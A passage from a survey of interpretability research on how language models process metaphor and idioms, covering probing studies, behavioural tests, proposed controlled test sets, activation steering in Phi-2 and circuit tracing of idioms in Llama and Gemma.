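| GPT-4o | 28.89 | 36.87 | 7.78 |
| o3-mini | 29.87 | 38.63 | 5.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.68 | 46.41 | 12.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.36 | 53.81 | 50.33 |

All seven models scored higher when the grammar was wrong, although Llama's gain was only half a point. Moving the metaphorical word elsewhere in the sentence had mixed effects, from a loss of about five points to a gain of almost 11. Ye and colleagues conclude that irregular syntax can be a cue for detecting metaphor, which would mean that the models respond partly to how odd a sentence is.

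But each MUNCH sentence contains a metaphor, so "accuracy" here is the share of sentences the model labels as metaphorical. If wrong grammar changed that share by the same amount for literal sentences, the models would still distinguish the two equally well. The comparison may also involve different sets of sentences, since only about 1,300 of the 2,900 have a version with the wrong part of speech.

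To measure lexical invariance, Ye and colleagues asked each model for 20 literal substitutes for a metaphorical word, once with its sentence and once without. They also did the reverse, asking for metaphorical substitutes for literal words. A pair of lists scored 100% if they shared any word. Otherwise, the score was the highest similarity between a word from one list and a word from the other. Average scores were 73% to 82% for literal substitutes and 65% to 79% for metaphorical ones. Even for relatively novel metaphors, more than half of DeepSeek-R1's pairs of lists shared a word.

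These scores suggest that models have some associations with a word that don't depend on the sentence. But one shared word among 20 is an easy threshold to meet, and ordinary literal words might score just as high. Ye and colleagues caution that the overlap doesn't show that the models ignore context.

The semantic alignment experiment tested whether models interpret metaphors correctly. It used pairs of metaphors with opposite meanings, such as "The computer is a race car" and "The computer is a turtle". A separate embedding model turned sentences into vectors. The human interpretations of both metaphors and a literal paraphrase by the tested model defined a plane, and Ye and colleagues measured how far the tested model's own interpretation was from it.

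The average distance from the plane ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4o to 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B. One model interpreted "The monks had the honor of a lawyer" as a privilege of legal representation, and this interpretation was 0.79 from the plane. An annotator rated interpretations from 0 (incorrect) to 2 (correct), and the average was 1.96 for 25 with small distances and 0.84 for 25 with large ones. The measure therefore detects some misreadings. But the plane also passes through the opposite interpretation, so "The computer runs fast" would have a distance of 0 as an interpretation of the turtle sentence.

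In a multiple-choice version with four options, models chose the correct interpretation 46% to 52% of the time. This is above the 25% expected from random guessing, though Ye and colleagues call it near chance.

### Lexical overlap and sentence length

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested whether models draw correct inferences from metaphors. Each model was given a premise, such as "Her mind is a steel trap", and classified whether it implied a second sentence, such as "She remembers everything, no matter how insignificant". They used seven models and five datasets, and had another model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally.

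The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the seven models, with prompts that explained the steps of the task. The edit distance is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence of the pair into the other, so a low value means high overlap. Each cell gives the result for the original sentences first, then for the literal paraphrases.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Edit distance | Tokens per sentence |
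|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.43%; 88.58% | 6.07; 24.22 | 7.33; 8.10 |
| IMPLI | 95.04%; 87.57% | 12.37; 35.21 | 9.10; 9.66 |
| FLUTE | 87.50%; 86.69% | 23.60; 37.20 | 8.74; 9.93 |
| Fig-QA | 85.24%; 80.57% | 27.31; 36.32 | 7.00; 7.58 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.47%; 88.63% | 101.44; 108.42 | 16.02; 16.73 |

Accuracy was lower on the literal paraphrases in all five datasets, which suggests that metaphor was not the main difficulty. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that lexical overlap and sentence length influence performance more than metaphorical content. Many of the original pairs differ by only a word or two because their makers created one sentence by replacing words in the other. The paraphrases remove this similarity.

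The evidence for overlap is decent in the first four datasets, where accuracy on the original sentences falls as the edit distance rises. Meta4XNLI, the only dataset of naturally occurring text, doesn't fit this pattern. It has the third-highest accuracy despite having by far the largest edit distance, which is partly due to its long sentences. The evidence for sentence length is weak. Fig-QA has the shortest sentences and the lowest accuracy, and the paraphrases are only about one token longer than the originals.

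Some paraphrases were also faulty. Command R+ rewrote "She was Channel's muse for seven years" to say that she had worked as a model. The new sentence doesn't imply that she was a muse, so Qwen's answer was right but counted as an error. Other paraphrases still contained metaphors, such as a "sharp" mind. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri don't report how many errors were of each kind, so it is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy comes from lower overlap.

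### What answers can reveal about hidden states

The hidden states may contain information about metaphor despite the poor detection scores. Llama-3.1-8B reported a metaphor in about half of the MUNCH sentences, whether or not the words were in order. Yet in the same model, Ghosh and Jiang's concreteness direction separated literal from figurative nouns in MUNCH very well. The two experiments used different selections from the dataset, but the contrast is large. A model may hold the information without using it when it answers, or its answers may follow the everyday sense of "metaphor", which may not cover a word like "appealed".

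Correct answers are equally ambiguous. A model that recognises that two sentences are nearly identical can get an inference right without interpreting the metaphor.

Behavioural evidence is most relevant to experiments that use the model's own labels. For example, if a model relies on oddness to choose between "literal" and "metaphoric", Li and colleagues' subspace will probably include oddness. This problem affects probes trained on human labels less, because the model's answers aren't used to train them.

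### How the other views can respond

Those who place metaphor in the middle layers can reply that a word's usual meaning and its context are part of what makes it a metaphor, rather than things that merely accompany it. The identification procedure requires both, so a good probe should use both. To detect metaphor, though, the probe must also use the relation between them. The resampled VUA data provides some evidence that a fine-tuned model uses this relation.

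The view that models separate literal and figurative uses by concreteness is largely compatible with the sceptics' position, since Ghosh and Jiang don't equate low concreteness with figurative meaning. Low concreteness and figurative meaning are also hard to separate in people. In *Metaphors are physical and abstract*, researchers combined each of 212 nouns with three adjectives to form a metaphorical, a concrete literal and an abstract literal phrase. The brain's electrical responses to nouns in the metaphorical phrases resembled those to abstract language.

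Steering along a direction changes what a model writes, so the direction can't be a shortcut that exists only in the probe. It could still be a shortcut that the model itself uses. The best response to this concern is the pilot study by Liu and colleagues, which controlled for meaning.

The results with hidden words are consistent with the view that later words carry the metaphorical reading. If the context provides most of the information, a probe on the surrounding words should do well.

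### A test set that removes the shortcuts

Psychologists have long had to control for the same problems, and their materials suggest how to do it:

- To control for word identity and sentence form, use the same word in the same frame. *The Neural Basis of Metaphor Comprehension* pairs "The relay was a sprint race" with "The math test was an intelligence race".
- To control for abstractness, add a literal sentence on the same subject. *Familiarity differentially affects right hemisphere contributions to processing metaphors and literals* uses "The jury grasped the concept", "The jury understood the concept" and "The daughter grasped the flowers".
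- To control for familiarity, have people rate the sentences. In the same experiment, the averages on a scale from 1 to 7 were 5.24 for the metaphors and 5.17 for the other sentences.
- To control for oddness, add sentences that make no sense. *Cross-language priming effects in bilingual novel metaphor processing* includes "This machine is an engine", "Motivation is an engine" and "A frog is an engine".

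Using the same word is not enough. The noun sentences from psychology in Boisson and colleagues' experiment gave BERT no useful information in the word itself, but with the word hidden it still scored 86.72. A motivation or a maths test is abstract, and BERT can presumably tell from this that a metaphor is coming. The contexts therefore have to be balanced too, which one can do by crossing two subjects with two nouns:

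| Subject | "… is a butcher" | "… is a surgeon" |
|---|---|---|
| "The eye doctor …" | metaphorical (careless) | literal |
| "The meat trader …" | literal | metaphorical (precise) |

The first pair is "The eye doctor is a butcher" and "The meat trader is a butcher". Both sentences have the same final word, grammar and number of words, and both subjects are people, so their concreteness should be similar. The second pair replaces "butcher" with "surgeon", which makes the sentence about the eye doctor literal and the one about the meat trader metaphorical. Each subject and each final word occurs once in a metaphorical sentence and once in a literal one, so a probe can't separate the two kinds by labelling particular words.

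The researcher would count how often a probe gives the metaphorical sentence of a pair the higher score. Suppose that a probe only adds up a score *s* for the subject and a score *w* for the noun. To get both pairs right, it would need:

*s*(eye doctor) + *w*(butcher) > *s*(meat trader) + *w*(butcher)

*s*(meat trader) + *w*(surgeon) > *s*(eye doctor) + *w*(surgeon)

The noun scores cancel, so the probe must score the eye doctor higher to get the first line right and the meat trader higher to get the second right. Unless the two scores are tied, such a probe gets exactly one of the two pairs right, an accuracy of 50%, whether it uses word identity, abstractness or any other property of the individual words. Accuracy above 50% means that the hidden states reflect the combination of words.

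A probe could still be detecting a mismatch between words rather than metaphor, since doctors are more closely associated with surgeons than with butchers. The set therefore also needs sentences that are unexpected but literal, such as "The eye doctor is a beekeeper", and sentences that are close to nonsense, such as "The eye doctor is a teaspoon".

Human raters would have to confirm the intended readings and rate each sentence for familiarity and its final noun for concreteness. The researcher would then keep only the sets in which the average ratings match. Perfect matching is unlikely. *Selective Metaphor Impairments After Left, Not Right, Hemisphere Injury* used software to choose 60 pairs from 400, matched for familiarity, length, word frequency and concreteness, but the metaphors were still harder to picture and less natural.

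With 200 such sets (400 pairs), the margin of error would be about five points. The researcher should first apply probes trained on LCC and VUA, then train new probes on half of the sets and test them on sets with different words. If both kinds of probe stayed near 50% at every layer, the sceptics would have a strong case. If only the new probes did well, the models would represent the distinction, but the older probes would have relied on something else. Researchers would then have to measure the layer curves again.

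The middle-layer view would be best supported if the older probes also did well, peaked in the middle layers and classified the beekeeper example as literal. The important result for Ghosh and Jiang's regressors is at layer 2. If the gap in estimated concreteness disappeared there, the early separation probably came from the surrounding words. If the gap remained in sets matched for concreteness in context, the regressors would be responding to something other than concreteness.

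To test steering, a researcher would compute a direction from half of the matched sets and add it to the model's activations while the model explains "butcher" in "The meat trader is a butcher". If the explanation changed from a man who cuts meat to a man who botches his work, that would favour the view that the model represents metaphor as a direction. If this direction had no more effect than a random one, while directions from unmatched sentences still worked, the earlier steering results would probably be due to the confounds.

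## Whether models map one domain onto another

Conceptual metaphor theory is about how one domain relates to another, and a probe could pass every test with the butcher and eye doctor examples without showing that a model relates domains in this way. *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types* (2026) uses Lakoff's definition of a conceptual metaphor as a mapping, in the mathematical sense, between the entities of two domains. In ARGUMENT IS WAR (linguists write such pairs in capitals), an attack corresponds to a criticism and a defence to a justification.

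### Mismatch, two domains and a mapping

There are three things a model might do with the sentence "She attacked his argument", and experiments on metaphor often don't separate them:

- It might register a mismatch, so that its hidden states reflect that "attacked" is out of place next to "argument". Knowing which words usually occur together is enough for this.
- It might represent both domains, so that one can read from its hidden states that the sentence borrows from war and that it is about an argument.
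- It might map one domain onto the other, using what it has learned about war to draw conclusions about the argument.

Only a mapping carries structure across. If *f* is the mapping, then *f*(attack) = criticism and *f*(defence) = justification, and relations in the source domain have to hold between the corresponding elements of the target domain:

if a defence answers an attack, then *f*(defence) answers *f*(attack)

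In other words, a justification answers a criticism. A model that represents both domains has "war" and "argument" but not necessarily *f*.

A correct conclusion about the target domain doesn't prove that a model mapped the source domain onto it. In the metaphor ARGUMENT IS WAR, for example, the training data includes a great deal of text about arguments, so a model could have learned that justifications answer criticisms without using anything it learned about war. Conventional metaphors are therefore poor test cases, because their target domains are well covered in training data.

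### Probes for the source and target domains

Aghazadeh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence by layer. They trained probes on the domain labels in the English part of LCC, using the same compression measure as for the metaphoricity probes but predicting a domain instead of a yes/no label. In one of LCC's Spanish examples, the word for "stuck" describes public debt, with BARRIER as the source domain and DEBT as the target.

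Information about the source domain was strongest in layers 2 to 6 of the 12-layer models, while information about the target domain generally increased with depth. This fits the researchers' reasoning for predicting that metaphoricity would peak in the middle layers. They infer that these layers are best for contrasting the two domains, since information about both can be extracted there.

The inference is reasonable, but it supports only the claim that a model could map one domain onto the other, not that it does. Suppose that a hidden state stores the source domain in its first hundred numbers and the target domain in the next hundred, and that no later layer combines them. Both probes would succeed, and their curves could have the shapes that Aghazadeh and colleagues found. Even if a layer did compare the two domains, it might compute only that they differ. That would be enough to detect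 a metaphor, and Aghazadeh and colleagues note that detection may not require finding the exact domains.

The source-domain curve may mostly reflect the word's ordinary meaning rather than metaphor. "Disease" belongs to the domain of disease whether a sentence is about gun ownership or measles, so a probe could predict the label from the word alone. Running the same probe on literal sentences would show whether the curve changes when the word is metaphorical. The target-domain curve could rise simply because deeper layers contain more information about a sentence's topic.

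The labels are also somewhat unreliable. *Does GPT-3 Grasp Metaphors?* (Wachowiak and Gromann, 2023) cites a Cohen's kappa of only 0.544 for agreement between LCC's annotators on the source domain, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators chose from 108 source domains, and many sentences presumably fit more than one. Their disagreement limits how well any probe can do, though it should affect all layers about equally.

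### Whether BERT's vectors take on the metaphorical meaning

An older study looked for the meaning of metaphors instead of their labels. Pedinotti, Di Palma and colleagues (2021), in *A howling success or a working sea?*, collected 47 conventional and 53 creative metaphors and matched each with a literal and a nonsense sentence. One set is "I could almost taste victory", "I can taste ginger in this cake" and "I could almost wash victory". Twenty English speakers rated how meaningful the sentences were, from 1 to 7.

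To get a comparable score from BERT, they hid one token at a time, recorded the probability that BERT gave to the correct token, and added up the logarithms:

PLL(W) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | all other tokens of W)

A higher score (closer to 0) means that the sentence was more predictable.

| Sentences | Human rating | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 5.45 | −3.01 | −3.04 |
| Conventional metaphor | 4.86 | −3.62 | −3.46 |
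| Creative metaphor | 3.69 | −4.10 | −4.04 |
| Nonsense | 2.70 | −4.96 | −4.93 |

BERT's averages fall in the same order as the human ones. The difference between creative metaphors and nonsense is statistically significant, but the differences between literal sentences and conventional metaphors, and between conventional and creative metaphors, are not. BERT therefore gives some unusual combinations higher scores than others. Pedinotti and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a personifying mapping from common phrases such as "whispering wind" and extended it to "The sea whispered on the sand". But they describe what BERT learns as associations between groups of words, and such associations could produce these scores without any correspondence between the elements of two domains.

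Their other experiment examined hidden states. For each metaphor, they chose two sets of "landmark" words, a few related to its metaphorical meaning and a few related to its literal one. For "A smile is an ambassador", the metaphorical landmarks were "message", "confident" and "express", and the literal ones were "official", "embassy" and "envoy". They then compared the cosine similarity of BERT's vectors to the two sets.

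The sum of all the word vectors in a sentence was significantly closer to the metaphorical landmarks in layers 9 to 11 of BERT base and 11 to 22 of BERT large, but the differences were small. At layer 10 of BERT base, the average similarity was 0.836 to the metaphorical landmarks and 0.827 to the others. In the best layer of each model, 61% of the metaphors were closer to the right landmarks for BERT base (layer 10 of 12) and 63% for BERT large (layer 20 of 24), compared with 47% for static GloVe vectors. With 100 metaphors, the margin of error is about ten points, and choosing the best layer slightly inflates the BERT percentages.

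Although the sentence as a whole leaned towards the metaphorical meaning, the vectors for the metaphorical words alone, such as "ambassador", were never significantly closer to the metaphorical landmarks. Even the best layer got only about 49% right in BERT base and 46% in BERT large. One explanation is that the rest of the sentence contributed the target domain directly. The vector for "smile" may well be close to "confident" and "express" whether or not anyone calls a smile an ambassador.

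However, this comparison could miss a real shift in the meaning of the metaphorical words, because "ambassador" will be close to "embassy" in almost any sentence. It would have been fairer to test whether a word such as "taste" is closer to its metaphorical landmarks in the sentence about victory than in the one about ginger cake. A positive result would still have shown only that the word takes on content from the target domain. The late peak fits the increase in target-domain information that Aghazadeh and colleagues found, and it has the same limitation.

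### Evidence from what models write

Wachowiak and Gromann tested whether GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose weights they could not access, could name the source domain of a metaphor. The prompt gave a sentence and its target domain, such as "You are wasting my time" and "time", and GPT-3 filled in the source domain. In this example, either money or a resource would count as correct. The best prompt contained 12 solved examples.

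| Test sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Lakoff's Master Metaphor List, English | 81.33% |
| LCC, English | 53.74% |
| LCC, Spanish | 34.65% |
| Literal sentences, English | 42.11% |

The researchers judged the answers themselves and accepted close matches. Fewer than 20 of the test sentences were literal, so the last figure is rough, but it suggests that GPT-3 often supplied a source domain for sentences that had none. In English, 27% of the errors were domains that nothing in the sentence suggested. For "Sally gave the idea to Sam", GPT-3 answered that ideas are children.

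In about 8% of the errors, which are more relevant to mapping, GPT-3 found the right general area but the wrong element of it. For "China is a fertile ground for revolt", it answered land when the expected source domain was plants. Wachowiak and Gromann didn't test whether GPT-3 could correctly match the elements of one domain to those of another, and they leave this to future research. For LOVE IS A JOURNEY, it would have to match lovers to travellers, difficulties to roadblocks and progress to distance travelled. Even a perfect list would prove little for this metaphor, because it is a textbook example and a model could recall the list.

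*How are metaphors processed by language models? The case of analogies* (Boisson, Ushio and colleagues, CoNLL 2024) treats metaphors as one kind of analogy. The study compared metaphorical analogies with other analogies and with anomalous ones, using perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. The gap between metaphorical and other analogies was smaller in larger models. Perplexity again provides evidence about mismatch rather than mapping between domains, since an analogy can have low perplexity because its words often occur together. Li and colleagues cite the study as earlier work on how models represent metaphor, but say it was not yet at the mechanistic level.

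These three studies are now mainly of historical interest, since much more capable models have replaced BERT and GPT-3. Some later research still relies on models' output. In *Automatic Extraction of Metaphoric Analogies from Literary Texts*, Boisson, Siddique and colleagues asked recent models to extract the concepts that make up a metaphorical analogy. This is closer to mapping than naming a domain is, because the model has to identify which concepts belong together. But the passages stated their analogies fairly explicitly, so a model could find much of the answer in the text.

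*Conceptual Metaphor Theory as a Prompting Paradigm for Large Language Models* (2025) instructs models to transfer properties and relationships from a source domain to a target. A model that follows these instructions can write out a mapping, but this doesn't show that it computes one when it reads an ordinary metaphor uninstructed. Ye and colleagues also warn that a model may focus on a conspicuous feature of the source and miss the one the metaphor is meant to carry over.

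### Reading and switching domains in Phi-2

More recently, Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, looked for domains inside Phi-2, a decoder-only model with 2.7 billion parameters, and concluded that metaphor consists of separate routes between domains, with no single feature for figurative language. His method subtracts the hidden states of two similar prompts and multiplies the difference by the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final state into scores for the next word:

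score differences = (*h*_met − *h*_lit) · *W*ᵀ

Here *h*_met and *h*_lit are the hidden states at the last token of the metaphorical and literal prompts, and *W* contains one vector for each word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words describe what the metaphorical prompt has and the literal one lacks, and the lowest-scoring words describe the reverse.

Tuomi used four adjectives. The prompts for "cold" were "The ice in the bucket was extremely cold. The temperature was" and "The reception at the party was extremely cold. The atmosphere was". The table shows some of the words he read out at layer 24 of 32.

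| Adjective | End of literal prompt | Words read out | End of metaphorical prompt | Words read out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | The temperature was | higher, Celsius, Fahrenheit | The atmosphere was | tense, atmosphere, mood |
| sharp | The blade was | blade, blades, stainless | The tone was | tone, sarcastic, condescending |
| bright | The light was | blinding, intensity, harsh | The child was | proud, gifted, amazed |
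| heavy | The weight was | load, exert, Hercules | The mood was | mood, tense, gloomy |

The metaphorical prompts lead to a different domain for each adjective, but the last sentence of each prompt already names that domain. After "The tone was", a model is likely to predict "sarcastic" whether or not the review was sharp, so the metaphor may have little effect on the readout. A control prompt such as "The review was extremely long. The tone was" would show how much the adjective contributes.

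Tuomi also intervened on the model by averaging the difference over three pairs of sentences for "cold" and injecting it into a fourth. Pushing a literal prompt towards emotion brought up "tense" and "chilly", and pushing a metaphorical one towards temperature brought up "below" and "freezing". This worked whichever pair he held out. When the model continued the text, a push of normal strength towards the literal domain switched the domain only for "cold". Doubling the strength also worked for "sharp" and "bright", but the model still continued "heavy" with "too dark".

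The directions influence which domain the model writes about. This isn't evidence that the model maps one domain onto the other, because a direction that only changed the topic from weather to feelings would have the same effect. Tuomi did not test whether the model drew different conclusions about the party.

Tuomi's claim that there is no single feature for figurative language seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that a general subspace outperformed domain-specific ones. Both could be right. Tuomi notes that his readout misses any component that doesn't line up with words in the vocabulary, so it could miss a general signal. His study is also small, and he selected his cases from several hundred readings.

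Research on analogies gives some reason to expect that models can carry structure from one domain to another. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) reports that the structure of analogous stories becomes easier to separate with a linear classifier in the middle layers. When models reasoned successfully, the tokens of the two stories also matched up more strongly, although the stories had few words in common. In another experiment, replacing the initial pair of entities in failed cases with one from successful cases changed the model's behaviour up to 38.4% of the time. The paper concludes that models still struggle to transfer the relation in the rest. These results concern relations between stories and between entities. A story analogy describes both sides at length, whereas a metaphor like "The debate is a war" requires the model to supply nearly all of the correspondences.

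### An intervention that would test for a mapping

To test for a mapping, a researcher could change the source domain inside the model and check whether its conclusions about the target change to match. Take "The debate is a war" and "The debate is a dance". The two metaphors support different answers to the same questions:

| Question about the debate | War | Dance |
|---|---|---|
| What is the other speaker? | An opponent | A partner |
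| What is a speaker doing when she concedes a point? | Losing | Cooperating |
| When has the debate gone well? | When one speaker has prevailed | When the speakers have responded well to each other |

She would first use distributed alignment search to learn a subspace that distinguishes war from dance in literal sentences, such as "They remembered the war". These sentences don't mention debates, so the subspace should not already contain conclusions about them. She would then give the model "The debate is a war", replace the war component with the dance component at "war" and at the full stop, and ask the questions. The replacement should be made in the middle layers, since replacing the whole embedding of "war" would be the same as rewriting the sentence.

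For each question, let *D* be the log-probability of the dance answer minus that of the war answer. The replacement should raise *D*, but it might do so simply because dancing brings the word "partner" to mind. To estimate this effect, the researcher would make the same replacement in a literal sentence, "The debate is about a war", and subtract:

mapping effect = (*D*_after − *D*_before)_metaphor − (*D*_after − *D*_before)_literal

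If *D* rises by 2.0 after the metaphor (from −1.5 to 0.5) and by 0.4 after the literal sentence (from −0.3 to 0.1), the effect is the difference, 1.6. The effect should appear for all three questions, while answers unrelated to the metaphor, such as the number of speakers, should stay the same. Random replacements of the same size should have little effect.

A model that had learned separate facts about warlike and dancelike debates could still pass this test. A stricter version keeps the source domain and swaps two of its elements. Suppose a researcher gives the model the sentence "The north team is the kitchen and the south team is the dining room" and asks which team makes something that the other uses. The answer is the north team, which the model can't get from training text about north and south teams. The researcher would learn a subspace that distinguishes kitchens from dining rooms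 in literal sentences, then swap the component in that subspace between the two phrases.

If the model uses the relation between a kitchen and a dining room to infer how the teams are related, its answer should switch to the south team when the two rooms are exchanged. A general association with food can't explain this switch, since both rooms are present before and after the exchange. Answers to other questions that depend on the same relation should switch too, such as which team has to wait if the other is late. The researcher would also vary the order of the teams and use many other pairs, such as a riverbed and a river or a lock and a key.

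A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have copied the correspondence to other tokens before the exchange, or the subspace might be incomplete. Tuomi's work on "hot dog" shows how an incomplete intervention can mislead. He tried to shift Phi-2's next word after "The cold dog was" from animals to food. At layer 20, making the dog more edible raised the share of food words to only 0.03, and making it less like a pet raised it to 0.01, but doing both raised it to 0.98. The researcher should therefore first confirm that her exchange reverses the answers to literal questions about kitchens and dining rooms. If it does, but the answers about the teams don't change at any layer before the model has processed the question, that would be evidence against a mapping.

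## Why there is almost no circuit-level account

Even a successful swap of the kitchen and the dining room would not show which parts of the model work out how the two teams are related. That would take a circuit, meaning a specific set of attention heads and MLPs, and the connections between them, that carry out a behaviour. Researchers have found circuits for simpler tasks. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) cites one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small in 2022, which continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It includes heads that copy information from the context and backup heads that help keep the circuit working when other parts fail. Researchers have found nothing comparable for metaphor so far, although work on idioms comes fairly close.

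### What a circuit account has to supply

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges are the paths between them. A circuit is a connected part of this graph. Activation patching can show that a node matters, but the patch's effect spreads through everything after that node. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) therefore says that finding a circuit also requires methods for studying the connections. One such method, path patching, changes what travels along a chosen path and leaves the rest of the network untouched (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025).

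Take "The lawyer is a shark", an example from Chakrabarti and colleagues. A researcher first needs a behaviour that she can measure. She could use the prompt "The lawyer is a shark. In court, the lawyer is very" and compare two continuations:

*D* = log P("aggressive") − log P("gentle")

She also needs a contrasting prompt, for instance the same text with "lamb" instead of "shark". Suppose *D* is 2 for the shark and −1 for the lamb. After an intervention that gives a value *D*′, the share of this difference that remains is:

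share = (*D*′ − *D*_lamb) / (*D*_shark − *D*_lamb)

A proposed circuit then has to pass three tests:

- It should be sufficient. The researcher keeps the circuit's activity from the shark prompt and replaces everything else with activity from the lamb prompt. If *D*′ is 1.7, the circuit alone preserves 2.7/3, or 90%, of the difference.
- It should be necessary. She now replaces only the circuit's activity and keeps everything else. If *D*′ falls to −0.7, the rest of the model preserves only 10%.
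- It should be no larger than needed. She removes parts of the circuit one at a time, and drops any whose removal makes no difference. Backup heads complicate this test, because a part can seem superfluous as long as another can replace it. She therefore has to remove some parts in groups.

A circuit-level account also has to explain what each component does. For example, MLPs at "shark" might retrieve facts about sharks, such as that they hunt and have fins, while attention heads at the same word bring in information about "lawyer". Later MLPs might then strengthen the properties that a lawyer can have and weaken the others, and other heads might carry the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts "aggressive". A full account would identify which head does what and which MLP receives its output. Nobody has demonstrated any of these steps for metaphor.

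The contrasting sentence limits what the researcher can find. "The lawyer is a lamb" is also a metaphor, so any part of the model that responds to metaphors in general would behave the same way in both runs and be left out of the circuit. Using "The fish is a shark" instead would include those parts, but also many that only distinguish lawyers from fish. She would need to find a circuit that holds across several contrasts.

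### What the literature contains

A literature search in late 2026 found no study that applied path patching or attribution graphs to metaphor. The search used only five queries, so it could have missed studies that describe their subject in other terms. It did find work on features, which are candidate circuit components.

Most of this work uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large collection of directions *dᵢ* and approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few of them:

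*h* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *fᵢdᵢ*

Here *b* is a constant vector and *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, which is zero for most features at any given token. Researchers then try to infer what a feature represents from the texts on which it is active. *Exploring Task Performance with Interpretable Models via Sparse Auto-Encoders* (2025) applies the method to task performance and cites earlier work on metaphor detection. But even a feature that was active only on metaphors would be a single node, without the connections that make up a circuit, and researchers would still need to determine whether it responds to metaphor or to something that accompanies it.

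Broader projects may have found metaphor features. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which describes a method for explaining features in words, cites LinguaLens, a 2025 study that uses sparse autoencoders to interpret linguistic mechanisms. The gap may therefore concern circuits more than features. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how well sparse autoencoders work in general.

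*Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs for an 18-layer model. The method trains a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLPs and traces how the substitute's features influence one another on a particular prompt. The graph describes this replacement model, so researchers have to check it by intervening on the original. A graph for "The lawyer is a shark" would be a natural starting point, and it would cover the MLPs, which several of the studies on figurative language leave out.

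Other recent work studies representations rather than circuits. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, tests whether people and models organise sarcasm, idioms and slang in similar ways.

The metaphor studies with the strongest claims about mechanism also don't identify a full circuit. Li and colleagues found a subspace at the full stop that controls many of the labels, but they didn't identify which heads and MLPs write the information there or which read it. Zeng and colleagues named heads and a connection from the ambiguous word to later words, but they didn't switch those heads off.

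### How two studies traced idioms

An idiom is a fixed phrase whose meaning doesn't follow from its words, such as "kick the bucket" for "die". In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) traced 245 idioms that also make sense literally. They gave their main model, the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, openings such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", where continuing with "old" or "sick" would indicate the figurative reading and "angry" or "mad" the literal one.

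To measure this, they had a larger Llama model predict the next word after a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so"). The figurative set contains the 20 words that the figurative paraphrase made most likely relative to the literal one, and the literal set contains the 20 at the other extreme. *F* is the total probability that the smaller model gives to the figurative set, and *L* is the total for the literal set.

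They then switched off one module at a time at the words of the idiom, replacing its output with the average over all the idiom sentences. Only the early layers mattered much. Switching off the attention module in layer 1 lowered *F* by 0.30 and raised *L* by 0.16, and switching off the MLPs in layers 0 to 2 had a similar effect. From layer 4 onwards, switching off a module had hardly any effect. Switching off the MLP in layer 0 also damaged the paraphrases, which served as a control. This suggests that the module does general processing, but in layer 1 the damage was much greater for the idioms.

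The same procedure for individual heads found 20 whose removal lowered *F* and raised *L*. Eighteen of them are in the first four layers. Oh and colleagues copied the activity of these heads and the early MLPs from the idiom into the literal paraphrase, and *F* rose by 0.17 on average while *L* fell by 0.29. Copying random components changed both by less than 0.01. The researchers conclude that the selected components are sufficient for the figurative reading. But the standard deviation of the change in *F* was 0.49. Because *F* lies between 0 and 1, a spread that large around an average rise of 0.17 means that copying lowered *F* for some idioms. Copying these components is also an easier test of sufficiency than keeping only them and replacing everything else.

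The study then followed the figurative and literal readings through the sentence. After layer 4, the hidden state at "because", the word right after the idiom, becomes more similar to the figurative paraphrase than to the literal one. Oh and colleagues call this a selection step. They suspected that the figurative reading reaches the prediction mainly through "because", while the literal one comes directly from the idiom's words. To separate the two routes, they either replaced the state at "because" with one from a paraphrase, or replaced the states of the idiom's words while restoring the original attention output at "because". The table shows the largest changes at any layer.

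| Route changed | Paraphrase inserted | Change in *F* | Change in *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through "because" | Figurative | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Through "because" | Literal | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Direct | Figurative | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Direct | Literal | −0.10 | +0.10 |

There is good evidence that a direct route carries the literal reading, since *L* falls by 0.25 when the figurative paraphrase replaces it there and by only 0.09 at "because". The figurative reading is less clearly tied to one route. Inserting the literal paraphrase lowers *F* by 0.10 in both cases, so these figures don't support the claim that "because" is its main route. In every sentence, "because" also comes immediately after the idiom, and other words might not play the same role, particularly if they don't introduce a reason.

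In another test, Oh and colleagues added a sentence before the idiom to settle its meaning. When the context called for the literal reading, switching off the MLP in layer 1 still lowered *F* by up to 0.33. The model apparently retrieves the idiom's stored meaning even when it doesn't fit, and attention in the following layers then adjusts the reading to the context.

Gomes came closer to a circuit by tracing connections as well as components. He studied eight idioms in Gemma 2 2B. For "That was a piece of cake", he compared the last word's hidden state with that in "That was easy". By layer 4 the cosine similarity was about 0.6, but it stayed below 0.45 when he changed "piece" to "slice" or "chunk". He then replaced connections one by one with their counterparts from the changed sentence, and kept those whose replacement changed the similarity by more than a threshold, usually between 0.004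 and 0.008.

Head 0 in layer 2 was important for six of the eight idioms, with losses in similarity of 0.09 to 0.20. To see how it recognises an idiom, Gomes multiplied the query vector of each idiom's last word by the key vectors of the verbs. A high score makes the head attend to the verb.

| Last word | kicked | hit | missed | faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bucket | 72 | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| sack | 14 | 81 | 25 | 44 |
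| boat | 18 | 6 | 70 | 8 |
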